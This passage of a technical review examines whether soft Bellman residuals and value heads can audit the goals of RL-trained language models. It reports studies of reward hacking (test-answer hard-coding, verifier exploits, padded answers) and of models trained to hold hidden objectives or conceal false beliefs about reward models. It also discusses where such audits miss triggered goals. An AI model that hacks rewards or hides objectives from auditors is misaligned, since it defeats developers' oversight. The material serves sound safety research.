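| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Extending the goal region mostly lowers the score for the true reward, because succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. The search can find a narrower goal that scores higher than the true reward, because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares and a reward for only those squares predicts its behavior better. An auditor looking for the highest score would therefore report a goal that nobody had trained the policy to pursue. With one goal square, the search's result scored lower than the true reward, so the search can also miss better explanations.

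The row with 10% random actions shows a weakness of fitting a single temperature. The best temperature is the one at which the soft-optimal policy earns the same average reward as the observed one. Occasional random steps near a cliff lose a lot of reward, so the matching policy probably has to be quite random everywhere. No temperature can reproduce the observed pattern of mistakes, because a soft-optimal policy makes a mistake less often when it loses more reward, while the observed policy makes large and small mistakes equally often.

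MEG also depends on the variables the investigator chooses. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes, so the paper warns that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would tell us little. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take this further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, asking whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness is a measure of how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. The objection applies equally to a soft Bellman check, because someone has to define the states and rewards. The results are still not arbitrary, since two descriptions of the goal can predict different behavior when someone replaces the cheese with other food.

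No published work seems to apply MEG itself to a language model. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the method estimates a model's relevant abilities in controlled tasks, calculates how well the model would do if it used them fully, and compares this with its actual performance. This helps separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort, which MEG can't do, but it tests only goals that someone has set.

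### Training without a temperature

Some training runs use neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty, so β is zero and the formula π = exp((Q − V)/β) is undefined. An optimal policy would then give worse actions zero probability. The network still outputs positive probabilities for them, but these depend on where training started and when it stopped.

A single choice between two actions shows the problem. Start with equal probabilities and train a softmax policy by following the exact gradient of expected reward, in very small steps. If the rewards differ by Δ, and t is the learning rate times the number of steps, the log-odds z of the better action satisfy

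z + sinh z = Δt.

At t = 10, a reward difference of 1 gives log-odds of 2.69, and a difference of 2 gives 3.50. Doubling the reward difference raises the log-odds by only 30%, whereas a softmax at a fixed temperature would double them. Both log-odds grow without limit as training continues. If an auditor chose β to fit one reward difference, it would give the wrong log-odds for the other.

A trained model's probabilities may also reflect which answers were already likely under the reference model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled complete answers from language models that had no reinforcement learning, in proportion to each answer's probability raised to a power above 1. This nearly matched the accuracy of GRPO-trained models on math problems and exceeded it on some other tasks. Similar accuracy does not show that the two methods give answers similar probabilities.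 But if training did simply raise answer probabilities to a power α > 1, log(π/π_ref) would equal (α − 1) log π_ref plus a constant. The implied reward would then favor answers that were likely under the reference model, even if the grader had rewarded only correct answers.

Part of the check still works without a temperature. For an optimal policy and its ordinary value function, V(s) − γE[V(s′)] equals the reward of any action the policy takes and is at least the reward of any other action. If the policy is deterministic, an accurate critic satisfies the equality whatever the policy is optimizing, so only the inequalities for actions not taken can fail. Even if those inequalities hold, more reward functions remain possible than with a softmax policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that reward inference based on strict optimality tolerates no error in the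 assumed model of behavior, while inference based on softmax models tolerates some.

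## Whether the value head is accurate enough, and whether the policy uses it

The examples so far used value heads that were exactly right about some reward, either the policy's own or the stated one. Real value heads are approximations learned from noisy outcomes. The check relies most on the change in value from one part of an answer to the next, and researchers who measured value heads in language models in 2026 found them weakest at estimating this change.

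### What training teaches a value head

PPO has the policy write a batch of responses and then moves the head's output at each token toward a target:

δₜ = rₜ + γV_old(sₜ₊₁) − V_old(sₜ)

targetₜ = V_old(sₜ) + δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here V_old is the head's output before the update. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the target depends on rewards received rather than on the head's later predictions. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, and the target is the total reward the response went on to earn. If also γ = 1 and the grader scores only finished answers, every token's target is the final grade.

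With unlimited training responses, the value head's best prediction for a partial answer is the average grade the current policy earns when it continues from there. If grades are 0 or 1, this is the probability that the policy finishes correctly. The prediction reflects the training reward, not any other goal the policy may have. It equals the soft-optimal value only if the policy has reached the optimum and the reward includes the KL penalty.

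Programs differ in where they apply the KL penalty, and this changes the residual. Some subtract β log(π/π_ref) from the reward at every token, so the head learns the soft value that the check requires. Others put the penalty in the policy's loss, where it doesn't affect the head's targets. With β = 0.01, an average divergence of 0.02 per token and 1,000 tokens to go, the values from the two kinds of head should differ by 0.2. Each token contributes only 0.0002, so the error from using the second kind of head barely shows in single residuals but adds up over a whole answer.

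The correct values are the same for any λ, but a lower λ can make the head's early errors last longer. At λ = 0.95, the grade of a response that ends 100 tokens later makes up only about 0.6% of the target, and the rest comes from the head's own predictions.

PPO can also succeed with a poor head. At λ = 1, the update for each token is proportional to the grade minus the head's output. For any function b(s) that doesn't depend on the action,

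Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. Errors in the head therefore make the policy's updates noisier without changing their average direction, at least before PPO's limits on the size of each update come into play. A capable policy is thus no evidence that its value head is accurate.

When a language model is trained with a critic, the critic is often a separate network, about as large as the policy and initialized from the same weights. In that case, the value function an auditor inspects shares no computation with the policy after training begins.

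### Critics that miss changes in value

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems and compared its critic's predictions with direct estimates of the value. They cut each of 64 responses at 19 evenly spaced points and had the policy finish each partial response 128 to 256 times. The share of completions with correct answers estimates the true value at that point to within about 0.06.

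These estimates often jumped between neighboring points, while the critic's output hardly changed and sometimes moved the wrong way. Li and colleagues call this "value flattening". As training continued, the critic became better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, but its outputs varied less within each response. The same thing happened in FrozenLake, a small game in which a character crosses a grid without falling into holes. The critic's values were smoother and less accurate on larger grids.

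A value head whose output is too flat would produce false alarms in an audit. With β = 0.1 and a grade only at the end, the value should rise by 0.23 at a useful token that training has made ten times as likely. If the head's output rises by only 0.02, the implied reward is 0.21, and an auditor would report a hidden reward for a token that simply leads to correct answers. With a completely flat head, the implied reward of every token before the last is β log(π/π_ref), so the head adds no information beyond the token probabilities.

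In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that critics are nearly flat in this way. They froze a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained a critic on its responses, and tested the critic on about 5,000 partial answers to 1,000 math problems. They compared it with the average grade of 40 responses to the same problem, which gives every token the same value. The mean error was 0.164 for this average and 0.161 for the critic on problems it had not been trained on. The two estimates were nearly identical for most partial answers. On science questions, the critic's error was slightly higher, at 0.220 against 0.215.

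Some of that error comes from the reference values, which Chen and colleagues estimated from only 20 continuations each. If the true value is 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 0.09, so even a perfect critic would have shown some error. But this noise affects both methods, and it can't explain why the critic's outputs were so close to the group average.

A less demanding test is whether the critic's output moves in the same direction as the policy's chance of finishing correctly. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a PPO critic's output did so 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint evaluated and 45.9% at the last, where guessing would give 50%. In one response, the policy wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, and its chance of finishing correctly fell by 0.99 while the critic's output rose by 0.04.

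Wang's and Li's teams share several members, so their findings are not independent of each other. Chen's team is separate. All three teams tested Qwen models, mostly on math. Li's team trained without a KL penalty, so their policies have no β, and their results concern the accuracy of the value head rather than the soft Bellman relation.

### Why the values become flat

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the shared target. Let v₁, …, v_T be the critic's outputs during one response, v̄ their average, and R the grade. Since the deviations from v̄ sum to zero, the average squared error splits into two parts:

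(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)².

The last term is the variance of the outputs within the response. For any one response, the loss penalizes all variation, even if the true value changed a lot.

This doesn't fully explain the flattening, because over many responses the correct values still give the lowest loss. If the policy finishes correctly from some point 90% of the time, an output of 0.9 has an average squared error of 0.09, while an output of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. *Start Classifying* (2026) makes the same point about squared-error training in general and concludes that the difficulty is in optimization and calibration. The critic is rarely trained on many responses that begin with exactly the same partial answer, so it has to learn the 90% from different partial answers with something in common.

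The states at neighboring tokens differ by a single token, so the critic represents them almost identically, and training adjusts it in nearly the same direction for each. Li and colleagues found that this similarity declined with the distance between tokens. Training on a long response therefore pushes the critic toward that response's grade thousands of times, with little information about which part of the response mattered.

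Their remedy is to apply the loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus 95% for very long responses. This raised the policy's average math accuracy from 37.6% to 45.6%. Using three random points gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Random points reduce the number of outputs in the variance term just as much, so the benefit seems to depend on where the points are. Using 16 or 64 points removed most of the gain.

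### Attempts to repair the critic

Other repairs change the form of the critic's output. Wang and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. When the grade is either correct or wrong,

log-odds V(s′) − log-odds V(s) = log( Pr(a | s, correct) / Pr(a | s, wrong) ).

The right-hand side compares how often the policy picks token a in correct responses with how often it does so in wrong ones. The critic outputs one number per token and converts the running total into a probability. The identity holds for any policy, so a critic that satisfies it gives no evidence that the policy is optimal.

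Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that a critic needs to reason before it gives a value. An ordinary critic does a fixed amount of sequential computation, and theorists have constructed tasks whose value functions are widely believed to require more. Those tasks are worst cases, but an experiment gave the argument some support. Ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all trained to predict the values of one fixed policy, had similar errors at every size, and the errors varied a lot with the random seed. Critics that wrote out their reasoning and then gave a score from 0 to 10 had lower errors, and their errors fell as the models grew.

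*Start Classifying* keeps the single forward pass but has the critic predict a probability distribution over 101 possible values and use the mean as its estimate. Training spreads each target over neighboring values. The table compares these repairs with ordinary critics. Paired accuracy figures are for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Repair | Effect on the critic | Policy's math accuracy, ordinary critic | Policy's math accuracy, repaired critic |
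|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at a few points (Li and colleagues) | Squared error within responses 11–36% lower | 37.6%, 48.5% | 45.6%, 50.5% |
| Summed log-odds (Wang and colleagues) | Direction of change right 52.7% of the time, up from 50.7% | 34.6%, 37.5% | 41.6%, 45.9% |
| Written reasoning (Shan and colleagues) | Squared error 0.053, down from 0.067 | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Distribution over values (*Start Classifying*) | Better calibration | 15.9% | 18.7% |

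The studies used different benchmarks, so the accuracy figures are comparable only within a row.

All four repairs helped the policy learn, but none comes close to the accuracy a token-by-token audit needs. The 52.7% comes from an experiment with a fixed policy, and it rose only to 53.9% when Wang and colleagues excluded changes too small to measure reliably. A critic slightly better than a coin flip can help training, which averages over a huge number of tokens, but an auditor can't rely on it to explain why the model wrote a particular sentence.

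The reasoning critic's scores are too coarse, moving in steps of 0.1. At β = 0.1, one step corresponds to making a token 2.7 times as likely. At β = 0.01, it corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, so nearly all the changes that training makes would be smaller than one step. Shan and colleagues also score segments of a response rather than tokens. When they had critics pick the best of eight candidate next segments, the reasoning critic succeeded 33% of the time and the ordinary one 20%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

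Good calibration is not enough either, because a critic can be perfectly calibrated without its output changing during an attempt at a problem. For example, a critic that always outputs the policy's success rate on the current problem is perfectly calibrated, since the policy solves 60% of the problems where the output is 0.6.

A stronger model can't simply replace the critic, because a value depends on who will finish the answer. A partial solution might be nearly certain to succeed if an expert continued it but likely to fail if the policy did. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the policy's chance of success, and its estimates had a mean squared error of 0.164. The error fell to 0.129 when they told GPT-5 the policy's size and average success rate and asked it to judge the policy's ability from the partial answer. Their 8-billion-parameter critic, trained on the policy's actual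 results, had an error of 0.051.

### Models trained without a value head

Many developers avoid these difficulties by using GRPO or another method without a critic, so the finished model has no value head for an auditor to examine.

The most direct substitute for the value head is to sample continuations, as Li and colleagues did to test their critic. VinePPO, a training method they discuss, also estimates values this way. The estimates are correct on average for whatever reward the auditor uses to grade the continuations. If training used a KL penalty, the auditor can get the soft value by subtracting β log(π/π_ref) from the reward along each continuation.

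Sampling requires many continuations because the check has to measure small differences between values. When values are near 0.5, the difference between two estimates, each based on K continuations, has a standard error of √(0.5/K). With 256 continuations per estimate, the standard error is 0.044, which is small enough to detect the rise of 0.23 expected at β = 0.1 when a token becomes ten times as likely. At β = 0.01 the expected rise is only 0.023, and reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 5,000 continuations at each point. Checking every token of a 1,000-token answer would then take about five million continuations. Wang and colleagues used 5.9 million to evaluate about 5,100 responses at nine points each.

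Checking the consistency condition over longer segments takes less computation because it requires values only at the two ends of each segment. However, the check no longer identifies which token within the segment is responsible for a residual.

Chen and colleagues avoid extra sampling by reusing the responses that training already produces. Their method Numca groups responses that have reached the same numbers so far and averages their grades. This reduced the error on math from 0.164 to 0.136 but didn't help on science questions, where intermediate numbers are rare. Hista extends this by giving more weight to responses with similar internal representations, and it improved on the group average in every subject they tested. However, averaging over similar answers can miss a detail that makes one of them wrong.

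Another approach, which Li and colleagues mention in connection with a method called VIMPO, is to derive an implicit value function without training a separate critic. If the derivation assumes that the policy is soft-optimal, the policy can't fail the consistency check.

### Small residuals and wrong values

Even with a value head available, summarizing many residuals as one number can be misleading. The most obvious summary is the average squared residual, which overstates the inconsistency when the environment is random. Kang gives the size of this bias for a single state and action:

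average squared residual = (true residual)² + γ² Var(V(s′)).

This follows from the rule that the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Only V(s′) varies, so only its variance appears. Suppose a model calls a search tool that works half the time, and the value is 0.9 when the tool works and 0.3 when it fails. The variance is 0.09, so a perfectly consistent policy and value function would appear to have a typical residual of 0.3. Collecting more data doesn't remove this bias.

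Two independent samples of the next state remove this bias, which doesn't arise in plain text. The auditor can call the tool twice from the same history, calculate a residual for each result, and multiply them. The average of this product is the square of the true residual. Kang notes that recorded data don't provide the second sample, so the auditor has to be able to rerun the environment.

A further problem remains when nothing is random. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, study ordinary value functions, without an entropy bonus, and show that nearly satisfying the Bellman equation does not make one accurate. If e(s,a) is the error in the estimated value of an action, the mismatch between the two sides of the equation is

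e(s,a) − γE[e(s′,a′)].

Value errors in the same direction at successive steps largely cancel in the Bellman mismatch. At γ = 0.99, a value function that is too high by 100 everywhere has a mismatch of only 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, at the same γ, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100 when the average mismatch is 1.

Missing data make this worse. If the data include a step into a state but no steps out of it, that state's value can be whatever number makes the equation hold, so infinitely many wrong value functions fit the data perfectly.

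Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with deterministic physics. They compared fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits the current value to a target that it holds fixed for a while, with a method that directly minimizes the mismatch. On a humanoid robot, with data from a very noisy version of the policy, the mean squared mismatch was 0.07 for the direct method and 484 for fitted Q-evaluation. But the direct method's values were off by 63% of the average true value, compared with only 10% for fitted Q-evaluation. The mismatch did correlate strongly with the value error when they compared value functions trained by the same method on the policy's own data.

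In models like OREO, whose training directly reduces soft Bellman residuals, a small residual could come from errors that cancel out.

The average squared mismatch can be the same for a perfectly accurate critic and one that ignores the answer. If training has no KL penalty and the policy solves a problem 60% of the time, a critic that outputs 0.6 throughout the answer has no mismatch until the last token, where the grade arrives and the squared mismatch averages 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A perfectly accurate critic has many smaller mismatches, because its output changes as the policy makes progress or mistakes. Each change averages zero given the answer so far, so the expected squares of the changes add up to the variance of the final grade, which is also 0.24. Comparing each critic's output with the success rate of continuations sampled from a few points in the answer would tell the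 two critics apart.

### Features behind the value output

Even if the value head is inaccurate, the network may contain better value information elsewhere. Researchers have looked for it by studying what the head responds to and by training probes on internal activations. For an auditor, it matters more whether the policy uses that information to choose its actions.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton and colleagues, 2020) examined an agent trained with PPO to play CoinRun, whose policy and value function share one network. The researchers used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers a chosen output. They grouped the layer's activations into a few features and found that many matched objects in the game. Coins raised the predicted chance of success, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it.

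The method also explained some errors in the value function. In one case, the predicted chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a background shape as a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the player's own character as a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the program's actions. An auditor checking consistency at those moments would have found large residuals caused by brief mistakes in perception.

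To test their interpretation, the researchers edited the network's weights to remove its response to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the failures they caused from 0.16% to 4.69%. The original network failed 32.2% of levels when buzzsaws were made invisible to it, so the edited network was still avoiding many buzzsaws and must have had other ways to detect them.

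These edits show that the policy relies on features that also contribute to the value output, but not that it relies on the value itself, because the network could detect a buzzsaw and pass that information separately to both outputs. The features may also be mislabeled. One that looks like a coin detector may partly detect the end of the level, which would fit what Langosco and colleagues found when they moved the coin.

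The features were readable only when training was varied enough. With only 100 training levels, the program's value output rose smoothly during each level and depended on irrelevant background objects. The program had apparently memorized how long each level took.

### Value information inside policy networks

The Pong study *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* looked for value information in separate policy and value networks. Its unsupervised probe used the fact that Pong is zero-sum, so a position should have opposite values for the two players. The probe found directions resembling value in the late layers of the value network. In the policy network, it found which side of the screen the ball was on and which way the ball was moving.

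The researchers trained probes using the value head's outputs as labels and could recover value from the policy network too. This is weak evidence that the policy represents value, because in Pong a probe could compute much of the value from the ball's position and direction. The study did not measure the probes' accuracy or the effect of changing the representations they found. The value network's estimates were also poor, since they stayed roughly constant until the ball had passed the player.

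Probes in language models have produced stronger results. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small networks to predict from a model's internal activations whether it would answer correctly. The networks needed fewer than 1% of the activation coordinates in a layer, and the researchers call these "value neurons". The predictions were only moderately accurate before the model began its answer, but much more accurate at the end of it.

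Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing the same number of random neurons left it between 73.4% and 77.0%. For other tasks, they tested only one layer, where removing value neurons also hurt performance on two reasoning benchmarks but had little effect on recalling facts.

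Removing these neurons lowers the model's accuracy, but perhaps not because they represent value. Removing anything essential to mathematical reasoning would also lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that some of the neurons may just have unusually large activations, so removing them could disrupt the model. The probe also learned to predict only whether an answer is correct, not value under some other goal.

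Raising or lowering the apparent value is a more specific test than deleting neurons. *The Value Axis* (2026) takes the difference between a language model's average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, then adds or subtracts this direction while the model works. It reports that its findings agree with work by Han and colleagues on a "functional welfare axis", which reinforcement learning recruits and which affects how often a model backtracks and how confident it says it is. These effects on behavior show that the model uses something along such directions. But they could come from confidence in the current approach, without the model comparing the values of different actions.

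*Represented but Not Used* (2026) tests that comparison directly, in a grid task and in WebShop, a simulated online store. It trains a probe to read value from a language model's activations, then changes the activations and measures whether the model shifts toward the action with the higher probe value. Some changes are made along the probe's direction. Others, in a method called Natural Value Transport, follow the changes in activations that normally accompany a difference in value. Controls apply changes of the same size in shuffled or random directions.

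Natural Value Transport found a region in the late layers to which the policy responded more consistently across the two tasks than it did to the probe's direction. The best direction for reading value may therefore not be one the policy uses. An auditor who replaced an inaccurate value head with an accurate probe could still be measuring information that doesn't affect the model's choices.

If the policy chooses actions by comparing internal values, the soft Bellman equation predicts both the direction and the size of its response to a change in those values. At β = 0.1, raising the value of one action's outcome by 0.1 should raise the log-odds of that action by 1. A policy that shifted in the right direction by a different amount would be using value information but would not be soft-optimal at that temperature.

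## Whether the check can catch reward hacking and hidden objectives

Even if the value head is accurate and the auditor knows β and the reference policy, whether the check exposes a bad objective depends on where that objective came from.

| Situation | Residuals on inputs like those in training | Residuals on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits a flaw in the stated reward | Near zero | Nonzero only if policy and value head generalize differently |
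| The policy learned a goal that matched the reward only during training | Near zero | Often nonzero |
| The policy has a goal that only a rare trigger activates | Near zero without the trigger | Near zero without the trigger |
| The reference policy already had the objective | Near zero | Often near zero |
| Training stopped early | Nonzero | Nonzero |
| The value head is inaccurate after all | Nonzero | Nonzero and usually larger |

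On ordinary inputs, the check fails most reliably in the last two situations, which need not involve a hidden objective at all.

### When the reward itself is flawed

If developers know exactly which reward they used, successful training makes the implied reward match it, even if that reward is a poor measure of what they wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) defines a "proxy gap", r* − r, where r is the training reward and r* is what the developers want. The soft Bellman residual can be zero no matter how large this gap is.

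For example, a coding model might earn a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests. A program that recognizes the test inputs and prints stored answers earns the same reward as a real solution. If the model learns this trick, an accurate value head predicts a high score once the trick appears in the text, and the policy makes those tokens more likely by the amount that consistency requires. An auditor who could score programs by r* would find the fault by comparing that score with the test reward, and would not need the policy's probabilities or the value head.

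*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task that involved replacing digits according to rules. The automatic verifier gave correct responses and hacks the same reward. The researchers first trained the model to imitate a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% responses that the verifier rejects. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell. When training included independent audits of accepted responses, correctness rose and hacks became rarer, even when each accepted response had only a 25% chance of being audited.

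GRPO has no value head, but the probabilities alone would have raised an alarm here. Take the model before GRPO as the reference, and let g, h and n be the probabilities it gives to correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. The soft-optimal policy for the verifier's reward gives correct responses a total probability of

g e^(1/β) / ( (g + h) e^(1/β) + n ),

which is never below g. With the training mixture above, it would rise from 0.3 toward 0.5 as β shrinks. Correctness fell instead, so an auditor who assumed soft-optimality would infer that hacks earn more than correct responses. The warning would be useful, but the explanation would be wrong, because the verifier scores both the same. The training process may be responsible. A basic policy-gradient step raises the logit of a response by an amount proportional to its probability times its advantage, so the more likely of two equally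 rewarded responses gains more.

Large changes in probability are not specific to hacking, though. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a small study in which a language model played Wordle with a 156-word vocabulary. Seven attempts to produce hacking with GRPO failed, so the author trained the model to imitate a program that collects points from a flawed score. The strongest resulting policy solved 64.5% of games, up from 53.0% for the starting model, but its score on a measure that also rewards speed fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

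The author then tried to recognize hacking policies from logs of an honest policy's games, using the ratios of the two policies' probabilities. For every hacking policy tested, and for the best honest improvement, the ratios were so extreme that the logs were useless for estimating performance. When the author compared hacking with harmless changes that produced equally variable ratios, none of six diagnostics was specific to hacking. The experiment used only one training seed in one game, but the soft Bellman check also relies on probability ratios, so it could also confuse hacking with harmless changes.

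### Goals that differ only in new conditions

Reward hacking keeps the training reward high, but Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization lowers it once conditions change. An auditor who can reproduce the new conditions will therefore notice a problem by measuring the reward. The check would be useful mainly for identifying the goal the policy pursues instead.

The check can't catch reward hacking or hidden objectives on the training inputs. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In the training mazes, seeking yellow objects and seeking lines earn the same reward, so the same policy and value function are optimal for both goals, and no amount of data from those mazes can separate them. The auditor has to think of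 a test where the two goals lead to different choices, such as offering the gem and the red line together.

In another experiment, the program earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. What the check would show depends on what the critic had learned:

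- If the critic correctly gave spare keys no value, there would be a positive residual at each detour to collect one.
- If the critic had also learned that every key leads to a reward, it could agree with the policy during the detours. The residual would appear only when the chests ran out and the predicted rewards did not arrive.

In the second case, the auditor would look for the fault in the wrong place. The CoinRun critic's output peaked at a wall that the character ran straight through, which shows that the two parts need not make the same mistake.

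Langosco and colleagues also describe a way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence without a value head. On a small grid, they calculate how likely a path is if the program is trying to reach some square, and how likely it is if the program has no goal. For a program that walked competently to the goal's old position, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was 0.9999. For one that got stuck when its starting position changed, it was 0.067. A soft Bellman residual could be large in both cases. The method needs a list of possible goals, which is easy to write for a grid but hard for a language model.

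### Goals with rare triggers

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviors so that others could practice finding them. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. An auditor who never mentions Anthropic is unlikely to notice this behavior.

A value head would not help the auditor detect a hidden behavior from prompts that lack its trigger. The residual for a token depends only on that token's probability, its reward, and the values just before and after it. If the trigger is part of the prompt, no response to another prompt can lead to it, so an accurate value head gives the same outputs for other prompts with or without the hidden behavior. If 1 in 10,000 prompts contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including it. The auditor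 would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance.

When the model's own actions can lead to the trigger, the values of earlier states reflect the extra reward there, but only slightly. A 1-in-10,000 chance of an extra reward of 1 raises the earlier value by 0.0001, which is much smaller than the errors researchers have measured in language-model critics.

This reasoning treats every input separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Training the model on one topic can therefore change its probabilities in unrelated text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use this effect to look for hidden objectives. They run a fine-tuned model and its base model on ordinary web text and subtract the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's. In each context, they record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then list the tokens recorded most often across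 all contexts. By default, they use the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts.

The difference in logits equals log(π/π_ref) up to a constant in each context. For a soft-optimal policy, this difference therefore ranks tokens in the same order as their soft advantages. Kocher and colleagues do not call it a reward, and their method does not require the policy to be soft-optimal.

They tested it on a replication of a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues built in 2025. Training had given this model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and further training had taught it to hide them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For instance, "chocolate" pointed to the belief that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. With Spanish or multilingual text, the method also found color words, which were related to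 a belief about answers in Spanish. These results suggest that a hidden objective is easier to find than the reasoning about separate inputs implies, though success still depends on the text used.

The tokens identify topics rather than goals. "Kotlin", a programming language, was also near the top of the list, but the token alone does not show that the model believes reward models penalize a particular feature of Kotlin code. Some tokens may reflect the style of the training documents. In another model, one group of tokens consisted almost entirely of all-caps fragments from document headings.

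Another problem is that tokens the model will almost never produce can have large implied rewards. Raising one token's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ adds 6.9 to its log-probability, while raising another's from 10% to 50% adds only 1.6, so the first token has the larger implied reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reduces this problem by giving more weight to tokens that at least one model is likely to produce. Kocher and colleagues instead use the unlikely tokens, because training may raise the probability of a hidden topic without making it likely enough to appear. An auditor looking for rare triggers could lose the evidence by removing those tokens.

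### Objectives that were there before training

A comparison with a reference policy reveals only what training changed. Suppose the reference policy in the two-state example already tampers 73.1% of the time. We train it on the stated reward (2 for "finish" and 0 for "tamper") with a KL penalty and β = 1. In s1, the soft value is

V(s1) = log( 0.269 e² + 0.731 e⁰ ) = 1.00,

and the optimal policy tampers 26.9% of the time. Every residual is zero, but tampering is more than twice as common as it would be if the reference policy had chosen each action half the time (11.9%). The excess comes from the reference policy, and dividing by π_ref removes it from the implied reward. An auditor worried about objectives from pretraining would have to compare the model with something else.

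Incomplete training can still look like a hidden reward, but the direction of the change can help tell them apart. If training in this example stops when the policy tampers half the time, the implied reward for "finish" is 1 higher than for "tamper", instead of 2. Stopping early can't make tampering more common than it was under the reference policy, so an increase in tampering would make a hidden reward more plausible. This isn't conclusive for a language model, because training on some inputs changes its behavior on others. The digit-replacement experiment also shows that training can reduce the probability of responses that the verifier rewards.

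### Reconstructing a reward from two models

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the published method closest to an implied-reward audit. It infers a reward by comparing a language model trained with human feedback to the model it started from. It treats a whole response as a single action and compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the soft value and doesn't use a value head.

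They assume that they can only sample from the two models, so they train a separate network R to estimate the reward. For each prompt, it sees one response y⁺ from the trained model and K responses y₁, …, y_K from the baseline, and has to pick out y⁺. The contrastive loss is

−log [ exp R(y⁺) / ( exp R(y⁺) + Σⱼ exp R(yⱼ) ) ].

To see why this recovers a reward, suppose an observer knew both models' probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given response came from the trained model is its ratio π/π_ref divided by the sum of the ratios for all the candidates. If one response has a ratio of 3 and four others have ratios of 0.75, the first came from the trained model with probability 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5. The loss is lowest when exp R is proportional to π/π_ref, so R equals log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. For a soft-optimal policy, log(π/π_ref) is itself the reward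 divided by β, plus another constant that depends only on the prompt.

Beigi and colleagues tested this with five known reward models, using Llama-2-7B as the baseline. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and averaged 0.865, so the 0.89 in the abstract is the best result, not the average. The Pearson correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. Both rewards were higher for the same response in 84–88% of pairs.

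As a further test, they trained the baseline on the reconstructed reward, R. GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to the original trained model's 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. This shows that R was a good estimate, but not that the original model was optimizing R. Training on an accurate estimate of a policy's log-ratio should reproduce the policy even if it is only a set of habits.

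The reconstructed reward R includes both legitimate preferences and hacks. To separate them, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. R is a linear function of its network's last hidden layer, so they can write R as a sum of contributions from these features. They then take 100 to 500 responses known to be hacks and flag the features that add an unusually large amount of reward to them. For a policy that had learned to write long answers, this method flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding.

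The total contribution of the flagged features detected hacked responses fairly well. The scores below give the probability that a random hacked response ranks above a random non-hacked one.

| Type of hacking | Flagged features | Original reward score | Simple rule for that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimization | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Long answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive refusals | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

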